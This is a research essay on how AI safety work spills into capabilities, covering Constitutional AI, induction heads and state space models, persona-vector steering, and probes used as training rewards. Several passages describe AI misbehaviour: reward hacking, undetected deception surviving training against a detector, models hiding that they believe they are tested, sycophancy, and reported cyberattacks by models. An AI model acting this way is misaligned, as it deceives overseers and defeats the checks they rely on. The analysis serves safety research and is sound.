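AI feedback, which replaces human ratings with a model's judgements, spread further. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Their earlier assistant had learned to dodge awkward questions because its raters rewarded evasive replies. They also wanted outsiders to be able to read the principles used in training, which nobody can extract from tens of thousands of private ratings. They expected people to eventually need AI help to supervise systems more capable than humans.

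Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers gave harmful requests, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, to a model trained only to be helpful. The model complied, and they then asked it to criticise its reply using a written principle and rewrite it. They trained a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this model produced pairs of replies, and an AI chose the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, and the rest worked like RLHF.

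About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels for harm, although people still supplied the helpfulness ratings. Raters found the new assistant less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, so the gain in that experiment was almost entirely in safety. The spillover comes from the labour saved, because a model that can judge harmlessness in place of human raters can judge other qualities too.

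To train a reward model for R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 clear results. The last stage of R1's training added this reward. In that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME mathematics score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Other things also changed in that stage, but AI feedback seems to have made R1 more pleasing to use without making it much better at mathematics. DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps because the model began to exploit them in longer training.

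Developers have since started using AI judges in reasoning training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers used other models to check science and mathematics answers, compare open-ended replies with a reference and grade research reports. On science and mathematics, the AI checkers beat a simple answer-matching program by 2.0% on average. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each task. Like a constitution, a rubric turns written standards into a reward, and it lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a stronger judge doesn't solve the problem of models exploiting the reward. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

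Developers would probably have adopted AI feedback soon anyway. As Bai and colleagues point out, RLHF already takes its reward from an AI model that imitates human raters. Once models could follow instructions, it was easy to ask one to compare two answers, and the savings gave every company a reason to do so. Constitutional AI showed early that AI feedback worked for harmlessness training, so it may have sped up wider adoption a little. Bai and colleagues were more worried that automating supervision could make decisions about AI behaviour harder to see.

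### Better oversight, better training signals

Constitutional AI and process supervision are both forms of scalable oversight. The safety case for scalable oversight is that a model trained on mistaken feedback may learn to pursue the wrong goal, such as giving answers that look right to the judge. More accurate feedback reduces that risk, but it also makes models more useful and easier to sell. That could shorten AI timelines and bring forward misuse, arms races or models that deceive their developers. Whether better feedback is good for safety overall depends on which of these risks is larger.

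Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers approve 20% of a model's faulty proofs, and an AI assistant helps them cut this to 5%. The model is now rewarded for persuasive errors a quarter as often. It also learns theorem proving from cleaner data. Both effects come from the same labels, so nobody can fund one without the other. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written mainly for capabilities researchers, recommends process supervision, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight as topics that serve both capabilities and alignment.

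*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows how closely improving a verifier can be tied to improving the model it checks. DeepSeek alternated between improving its verifier and using it to improve the model that wrote proofs, and the better proofs then gave the verifier harder material to learn from. The company did this to improve mathematical performance and did not need a safety grant to do it.

Developers have less reason to pay for oversight that catches errors that please users. An assistant that flatters its users or steers their preferences may earn higher ratings than an honest one, so catching this behavior could lower the ratings. Research on such errors has less capabilities spillover than research on proofs, but for the same reason companies are less likely to adopt the results on their own.

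## Interpretability findings that inspired new model designs

Unlike RLHF and AI feedback, which change a model directly, mechanistic interpretability mostly produces explanations of how existing models work. Its spillover into capabilities therefore usually depends on someone else using an explanation to build something. The best-documented case began with a March 2022 Anthropic paper on a small circuit in language models. The paper has had a faint influence on some of the leading open models of 2026.

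### Induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most large language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, these heads make the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

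Suppose a story introduces a character as Tavi Orlen, each name being one token, and the model later reaches "Tavi" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about the previous token into each token. "Orlen" now carries a note that it came after "Tavi".
2. At the second "Tavi", a head in a later layer looks for a token whose note matches, and finds "Orlen". This is the induction head.
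3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "Orlen".

The model does not need to have seen the name in training, because the rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by showing models random tokens and then repeating them.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, the ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. The paper measures this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In the models studied, most of it appeared during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the improvement occurred. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence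 for large models was only correlational, and the paper calls its overall case "preliminary and indirect".

Their motive was safety. In-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long text, and an ability that appears suddenly in training could be dangerous.

### From the circuit to H3

Attention is expensive for long texts. It compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, and the cost is O(n²), meaning that it grows in proportion to n². State space models avoid these comparisons. They read tokens in order and keep a state, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the text so far:

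xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. Because the same matrices apply at every position, a fast Fourier transform can process the whole text at once in O(n log n) steps. If a text grows from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, n² grows 4,096-fold and n log n only about 102-fold.

In 2022 these models still predicted text worse than transformers did. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks to find out why, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such tasks explain most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a string of 30 tokens contains a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then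 "a", and must answer "2". They trained two-layer models on each task:

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, designed for language | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different places. They built H3 to do both. It contains two state space models and multiplies signals together to compare them. When H3 reads the "2" in the example, one state space model still holds the previous token, "a". Multiplication lets the "2" through to the other state space model, which stores it. At the final "a", another multiplication releases the stored "2".

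The part of H3 that holds the previous token does the same job as the early-layer head in the induction circuit. Fu and colleagues also sketched how attention would solve associative recall, based on Olsson and colleagues' construction. The first layer in their sketch performs the same one-token shift. The interpretability work evidently informed their understanding of the mechanism as well as their choice of tests.

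H3 also did well on ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, a transformer scored 20.6, H3 21.0 and Gated State Spaces 24.0. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the transformer. Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a version with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

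A hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers scored a perplexity of 19.8. H3's design therefore improved perplexity by 3.0 points without attention but by only 0.2 points with it, presumably because two attention layers can already do most of the recall. Leading models later adopted these ideas in hybrid form, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much the design mattered.

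### Hyena, Mamba and harder tests

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Hyena alternates multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole earlier text, and can repeat this any number of times. H3 is the special case with two rounds. Poli and colleagues called the induction and recall tasks "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" and made them harder by using longer texts and larger vocabularies. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

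A Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a similar transformer on ordinary text with about 20% less training computation. At 64,000 tokens Hyena was 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention, although attention was faster on texts shorter than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Poli and colleagues also found that designs ranked in the same order on the small tasks as on ordinary text. This may have been the most useful result for other designers, because it suggested that they could screen ideas on small tasks, using little computation, before training a full language model.

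The synthetic tests turned out to be too easy. *Zoology* (2023) compares 17 models and finds that the best designs built from multiplication and convolutions (the type that includes H3 and Hyena) trail attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Differences in recalling something from earlier in the text explain 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at such recall than a convolution-based model with 1.4 billion, even though designs of that type had solved the synthetic tests perfectly. According to *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), attention can recall at a fixed width, while these designs must become wider as texts get longer. *Zoology* introduces a harder test in which a model has to look up several items in one text.

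In December 2023, a year after H3, Gu and Dao introduced a better design in *Mamba*. They let the matrices that write to and read from the state depend on the current token, so that a model can store a name and ignore an "um". This change meant that a single convolution could no longer process the text, but they found another fast method whose computation grows in direct proportion to length. They motivated the change with two tasks, including the induction head task, and adapted their basic block from H3's. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction head task at a million tokens, while no other method they tested worked beyond twice its training length. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for an H3 hybrid of about the same size. Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers, so the idea passed partly through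 one person.

### What remained by 2026

In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 publicly documented model releases. They found no hybrids among the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026, up to late September. These figures overstate the influence of state space models because they also include models that mix different kinds of attention.

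Their list of 11 high-performing open models is more informative. Five of them (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three Qwen3.8 models) have, for each attention layer, about three layers that carry a fixed-size state. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites, combines attention with Mamba itself. All 11 listed models kept some attention that can look up individual earlier tokens.

The practical gain is mostly that long texts cost less to process. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test with a million tokens in which Kimi Linear, an earlier model of this type, took 1.84 milliseconds to produce each token and a conventional design took 11.48. At around 4,000 tokens the difference was marginal. The savings on long texts are still a capability gain, because they let a model work through more code or documents for the same money.

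These models can be traced back to the induction head paper. Kimi K3 and the Qwen models use variants of a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which takes its method of forgetting from Mamba's successor. But other ideas contributed at every step. State space models and linear attention both came before the induction head paper. Linear attention needs less compute than standard attention and, like state space models, keeps a fixed-size state. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper unrelated to interpreting transformers. Gu and Dao show that the gates of much older recurrent networks are a special case of their mechanism. The Gated State Spaces team had already built a hybrid that kept a few attention layers.

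Interpretability researchers mainly gave the designers a reason to think that a toy problem, the induction head task, was worth solving. The designers already knew that state space models lagged behind transformers. Olsson and colleagues gave them grounds to suspect that poor recall was the cause, and a simple way to test for it. Researchers kept using this test after H3 and Hyena. *Geometric SSM* (2025) uses it to compare designs, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) is about the same weakness.

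Without the induction head paper, somebody would probably still have found that recall explained the gap by examining errors on ordinary text, as the *Zoology* team did, though that team already knew where to look. My best reading of the record is that the paper sped up work on one family of efficient designs by months, but nobody has measured the effect. Tan and colleagues also warn that their lists don't show that any type of attention makes a model better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use such layers.

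### The 2023 debate

H3 worried some people in AI safety as soon as it appeared. Nate Soares had long praised interpretability in public, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) he explained why he did not want all of it to stay open. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. Still, he expected that if the field became good enough to make a strategic difference, researchers would stumble on serious capability improvements before they made AI safe, and would have to stop publishing openly before then. He proposed a network of researchers across organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier of capabilities. His employer, MIRI, already kept some of its research secret. He added that anyone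 arguing for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, which he considered a far bigger problem.

One commenter replied to Soares that secrecy does more harm than he assumed. If interpretability depends on one big insight, a small group could keep it private. But if it improves as software does, through thousands of users who report faults and make small improvements, a closed group will end up with poor tools. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where every developer could easily look inside a model. Another commenter had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability gains, because most advances came from tinkering with architectures. A conversation with Oliver Habryka and others raised the possibility that tinkering would become too expensive as models grew, and that developers would then turn to interpretability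 for ideas.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan proposed judging each publication separately. Chan later recalled that alarm about H3 on Twitter had helped prompt their post. They identified three ways interpretability could help capabilities: it could yield a direct insight, motivate somebody else's design, or produce a tool that speeds up training work. They knew of two papers of the second kind, whose authors had confirmed that the induction head work was a core motivation.

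Hobbhahn and Chan wanted most work published because openness brings in new researchers, subjects findings to criticism and helps newcomers get noticed. But nobody can take an idea back once it is online, so they advised caution with anything that might help capabilities a lot. They described four levels of publication, from the smallest audience to the largest: a private document for a trusted circle, a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint and a conference paper. Risky results would start in the trusted circle. They thought foundational insights carried the most risk, methods for detecting what a model represents less, and further examples of a known phenomenon very little.

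A rule that foundational insights about the dominant architecture should first go to a small audience would have applied to the induction head paper. But a reviewer in March 2022 would have had to guess that the readers who mattered were people building a rival to attention. Limiting the audience would also have kept the finding from most of the interpretability researchers who later built on it.

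Hobbhahn and Chan collected other researchers' opinions, which differed widely. Richard Ngo wanted almost all mechanistic interpretability published and was far less worried about its side effects than about other issues, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies. Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the induction head paper, also favoured publishing nearly everything. Nanda considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for a field that needed to grow quickly, and thought beginners worried far too much about it, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to advance capabilities. Nanda still thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without adding to anyone's understanding of them.

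A commenter who admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits still thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful. Nanda saw a large benefit in attracting good researchers to the subject. The commenter replied that fascinating work attracts capabilities researchers too, and gave Hyena as an example.

Nanda and Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, both thought that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. Funders can follow this advice more easily than a scheme of graded publication, because they have much more control over the choice of project than over what happens to the results. But the harm has to be foreseeable from the proposal, and in the induction head case it probably wasn't.

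### Does a harmless record mean anything?

Lucius Bushnaq, also an interpretability researcher, thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because the field was "really bad". Bushnaq suspected that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Developers had found current architectures largely through guesswork, so people with that understanding would probably see how to build far better ones. Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements before they were needed. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly expected more useful tools to be more dangerous. They added that because a few findings have most of the impact, publishing five minor results without harm does not show that a major one will be harmless.

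The reasoning is sound within its limits. If a tool is too crude to help anyone, its record can't show who would benefit from a better one. The history of induction heads is consistent with this, since their discovery was one of interpretability's clearest successes and also the one that inspired new model designs.

However, H3's designers needed far less understanding than Bushnaq described. A short account of what one circuit does was enough to suggest a test, and the test guided the design. Spillover can therefore come from early, shallow findings, which is a problem for Soares's plan to keep research open now and close it when the field nears something powerful.

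The same weakness explains why interpretability had done little for safety by 2023, as Nanda pointed out. Anyone who discounts the lack of harm so far for this reason should also discount the lack of benefit, which leaves both sides relying on forecasts. The argument gives researchers good reason to revisit their publication habits as their tools improve. It is a weak reason to refuse a grant today, and Soares, who made a version of it, wanted the field to grow.

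In a later discussion of H3, Chan noted that no advance inspired by interpretability had yet contributed to a leading model. Chan expected few such advances to survive as models grew, because large-scale training tends to make hand-designed structure unnecessary. This forecast has held up only partly. H3 and Hyena faded quickly, but layers with a fixed-size state now appear in models with more than two trillion parameters. That general approach survived scaling, though it is unclear how much credit interpretability deserves for it.

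### Do capabilities gain more because more people work on them?

A commenter in the same discussion argued that interpretability as a whole was probably harmful. The commenter reasoned that any finding can help either alignment or capabilities research, but that capabilities research will benefit more because it is easier and employs many more people.

The more people read a finding, the more likely it is that someone will use it. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of seeing a use for it, the chance that at least one of 20 alignment researchers does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Among 1,000 capabilities researchers, it is almost 100%.

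Headcount alone doesn't determine which group gains more. Another commenter pointed out that capabilities research may be easier because there are many ways to make progress, in which case one more adds little. Alignment researchers might have hardly any workable approaches and gain a great deal from one. A large workforce also finds substitutes sooner, which reduces counterfactual acceleration. H3, for example, joined a crowded field, a rival hybrid nearly matched it from the start, and a better design replaced it within a year. But the replacement borrowed from H3, and a large workforce can build on a borrowed idea faster than a small one can.

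The critic also said that far more papers seemed to use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment. The critic knew of only one new alignment method that interpretability had produced, which steers a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Chan named two more candidates, a similar steering technique and a way to edit facts stored in a model. Chan also objected that most interpretability researchers were trying to understand models thoroughly, and that it was unfair to judge them so early by counting methods.

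The critic proposed studying models' values specifically, so that any use of the findings would more likely be for alignment. The other commenter replied that narrow projects solve problems researchers already know about, while broad ones may reveal problems nobody has thought to look for. A funder who accepts the critic's worry could therefore keep funding interpretability but favour narrower proposals, at the risk of missing problems that broader work might have revealed.

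## Interpretability used in training models

H3's designers borrowed an idea from interpretability to build a new kind of model. Since 2025, researchers have also used a model's internal activity to control what that model learns. This is a more direct route to spillover because it doesn't require inventing a new architecture. In most published experiments, the models behaved better and scored about the same on general tests, but some of the researchers expect much larger gains.

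### Steering along a direction

As a model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. Some character traits correspond roughly to a direction in this stream, a fixed pattern that is stronger when the model shows the trait. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, named these directions persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one from a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

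persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

They compare layers and keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

The obvious way to use the vector is to subtract it while the model is answering. Preventative steering does something that looks backwards. Developers add the vector during fine-tuning and take it away before anyone uses the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which compares the method with newer ones, writes the training step as

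h ← h + αv,

where h is the residual stream, v is the vector and α sets the strength.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores 1 on the sycophancy direction and its training examples reflect a score of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's score rises to 5. If researchers instead add 4 along that direction during training, the model already fits the examples in that respect, so training puts little pressure on the weights to make it more sycophantic. When the researchers remove the 4 afterward, the model's score returns to about 1, but it keeps what else it learned from the examples.

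Teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more, because a true fact that is new to the model looks much like a made-up one. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested whether the method prevents this. They took 1,000 facts from after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and turned each into 20 short conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but increased hallucination. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering also returned hallucination to its original level, with accuracy at 79%.

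Preventative steering preserved general ability, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, whereas subtraction lowered it. The gain was in safety, and accuracy on the new facts fell by 14 points. The method is still commercially useful because it greatly reduces the alignment tax for a company that wants to update a model without making it less reliable.

A steady MMLU score doesn't show whether steering changes other safety behaviour. To test this, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that made them hallucinate or flatter, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded. Without steering, the trait score in the last column was between 89% and 100%.

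| Trait and model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
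| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination made the models refuse far more harmful requests, but they still hallucinated nearly as much. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened their refusals, and Tang and colleagues think steering may mainly have undone that damage. Steering against sycophancy had small effects, and their direction varied across the three safety tests. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences are weak evidence.

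The trait was also much harder to suppress here than in Chen and Arditi's experiment, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The training data also differed. It strongly encouraged the trait in one study and consisted of true facts in the other.

### Filtering what the model learns

Developers can also block part of what a set of examples teaches. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many components, most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers can label many of these with a concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports an experiment with ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking components related to artifacts in the data during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number related to mortality made them worse.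 The improvement depended on which concepts the researchers blocked. The model became more useful at one specialised task, with no sign of a change in general ability.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to apply this kind of selection to every training example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates the idea with a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach the model both habits. To see what a text would teach, Goodfire gives each component a score:

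score = average over tokens of a(d · g),

where a is how active the component is, d is its direction and g is the gradient, which shows how changing the activity would affect the model's error. A score far from zero means that training on the text would affect that component. In the pirate text the scores picked out arithmetic and pirate speech, and also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

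A developer who wants the model to learn only the arithmetic can't just delete the pirate directions from the gradient, because the examples still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire reports that other algorithms do work, but its essay doesn't describe them. Its principle is "not fighting backprop" (the procedure that calculates the gradients). Preventative steering, which Goodfire lists among its inspirations, follows the same principle by removing the pressure to learn a trait.

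### Using an internal signal as a reward

Goodfire's own experiment used internal activity to score a model's behaviour. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to invent fewer facts. Checking every claim with a web search is expensive, so they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to imitate the checker. Their method had four steps:

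1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled the claims in long answers as supported or hallucinated. One probe learned to locate claims and another to predict the labels.
2. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a reply.
3. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimated the probability that the reply resolved the error. They read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the reply.
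4. The reward was this probability multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning then made highly rewarded replies more likely.

The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when the probes also monitored its answers in use and the best of 32 replies was chosen for each flagged claim. Inserting the replies into the answer as Gemma wrote it accounted for 35 points of this reduction, because it made the rest of the answer more careful. Another 13 points came from the errors the replies resolved, and only 10 came from the model inventing less without help. The same monitor and inserted replies reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half of the headline result did not require training on the internal signal. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, although Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by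 hand.

The model's general ability stayed about the same. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, its GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 27.3%, and its scores on eight other tests changed by less than a point. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so its improved reliability did not come from saying less.

The training improved both safety and usefulness. The Pragmatic AI Safety series counted accuracy as a general capability, and calibration and honesty as safety. Retracting a doubtful claim is mostly calibration, while correcting it also takes knowledge. The trained model properly retracted 36% of the hallucinations the monitor caught and corrected 22%. By the series' standard, more of the improvement was in safety, though customers would pay for both kinds.

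The method's low cost matters more for spillover than these benchmark scores do. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. They suggest using the same approach to reduce sycophancy and to make code and reasoning less wordy. Developers already pay for AI judges to score work that no program can check, and a much cheaper judge would let them score more of it.

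The probes also outperformed Gemma's own written grades by nearly 15 percentage points when used to choose among 256 replies. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its errors that its written grades didn't reflect. Hendrycks had predicted this kind of spillover from lie detectors.

### Models shaped by understanding

The safety case for this work starts from the fact that developers can see little of what a model learns during training. Goodfire describes the usual process as training a model, testing it, adjusting the setup and trying again, in the hope that the tests catch everything important. The tests often miss something important. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive in other situations. If developers could see the model learning to deceive, they could reject that change and keep the rest of the training. Goodfire compares this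 shift in method to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

Another argument is that some goals are easier to specify inside a model than in its behaviour. A model that acts well for good reasons can behave identically to one that acts well because it believes someone is watching. An interpretability researcher makes this point in the forum post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. The researcher doesn't know whether using model internals in training would make leading models safer, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

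Goodfire also promises that models will learn from fewer examples and from feedback in ordinary language, and it expects a "dramatically better return to scale". A method that achieved this would advance general capabilities by any definition. Goodfire writes that it is not trying to build superintelligence through AI that improves itself, and that it wants to speed up alignment because others appear to be racing. Goodfire may be sincere, but other companies could use a published method however they liked.

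Christopher Potts of Stanford University sees improving models as a reason to do interpretability research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responded to researchers who dismiss the field as mere analysis, arguing that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. His examples include H3; a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which led to a record-setting classifier; and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved vision models. He advised the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety".

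Potts's reasons included interpretability's record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts still thought interpretability could help with safety in the long run, and would invest in it to prepare for a time when behavioural tests stop working.

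Potts defines interpretability very broadly, and even includes informal studies of why models struggled with long texts. On that definition, interpretability has contributed a great deal to capabilities, and a safety funder might read his list of successes as a list of spillovers. But most of the contribution came from people trying to improve models, who would have done the work without safety grants.

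### Is it a tool for improving products?

Goodfire announced its training agenda together with a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Critics on the forum doubted that Goodfire could justify this valuation without eventually helping leading companies train their models. The post's author thought this was probably not Goodfire's main plan, because it already had customers for scientific work, but was somewhat unsure where the profits would come from.

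The author and commenters disagreed about how soon companies might adopt such methods. The author thought that adding internal signals to a leading company's training software would be so much trouble that a company would do it only for a major gain. One commenter replied that using a probe's output as a reward would take "at most a few days" to implement. Another said that the reward models in RLHF are already close to being probes on a model's last layer. If the commenters are right, the obstacle is small, and Prasad and colleagues' savings give companies a reason to overcome it.

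That would make interpretability a normal part of product development, but it wouldn't show that safety grants had caused the change. Goodfire has private investors, and other companies could also afford the research. The spillover argument is stronger for early public work such as persona vectors, which came from an Anthropic fellowship programme and was one of Goodfire's starting points.

### Training against a detector

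The other objection is that training can ruin the tools researchers use to check whether a model is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026) quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about language models.

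Suppose a detector catches 90 of a model's 100 deceptive answers, and developers penalise the model for those 90. If training eliminates everything the detector can catch, the model will be less deceptive, but the detector will miss all the deception that remains. The developers may then release the model because the detector finds no deception. If deception helps the model earn rewards, training will also make the undetected kind more common.

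Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. Training doesn't change how the copy represents a claim, so the model can't improve its reward by changing its own internal representations. It can still learn to write text that causes the probes to misread the copy. This is ordinary reward model exploitation, and it's less worrying than learning to hide internal representations because people can read the text. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, so the model had not become harder to read in this respect.

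This is encouraging evidence about one behaviour in a 12-billion-parameter model after 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. Byrnes makes a related point about a design in which the reward cannot directly change the beliefs that a detector reads. Training would not directly create a way to evade the detector, but if the model found one by chance, the reward would reinforce it.

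According to the forum post, such methods should work best when the model has an acceptable alternative, since training tends to take the easiest path. For example, reducing pirate speech leaves the model an easy way to do the arithmetic. The post raises a greater concern about developers who retrain a probe every hundred steps, which would probably work better but might produce a model that no probe can read.

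Critics answered that safety researchers need at least one detector that nobody has trained against. One feared that companies would adopt any method that seemed to stop reward hacking (a model earning its reward by cheating) without checking whether the cheating continued undetected. Companies have a commercial incentive to adopt such methods because agents that cheat are bad products. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire built probes to detect the cheating, and a developer could also try using them as a reward.

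Goodfire's answer is to use interpretability tools that take little compute for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that many current tools share assumptions, so training that defeats one might defeat others. Nobody has tested this division in training a leading model. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* notes that choosing which parts of the gradient to use differs from punishing "bad thoughts", but leaves open whether the difference is enough.

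The two objections support opposite uses of internal signals in training. Someone worried about spillover would want them used only for safety, but the forum post tentatively suggests that using them only for capabilities would damage auditing much less. Training a model to write tidier code is unlikely to teach it to evade a lie detector, but training it not to deceive might.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

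In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to understand models completely and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems.

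The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't express and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One of its tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), turns a model's internal activity into text. It consists of one model trained to describe the activity and another trained to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move towards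 directly useful work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

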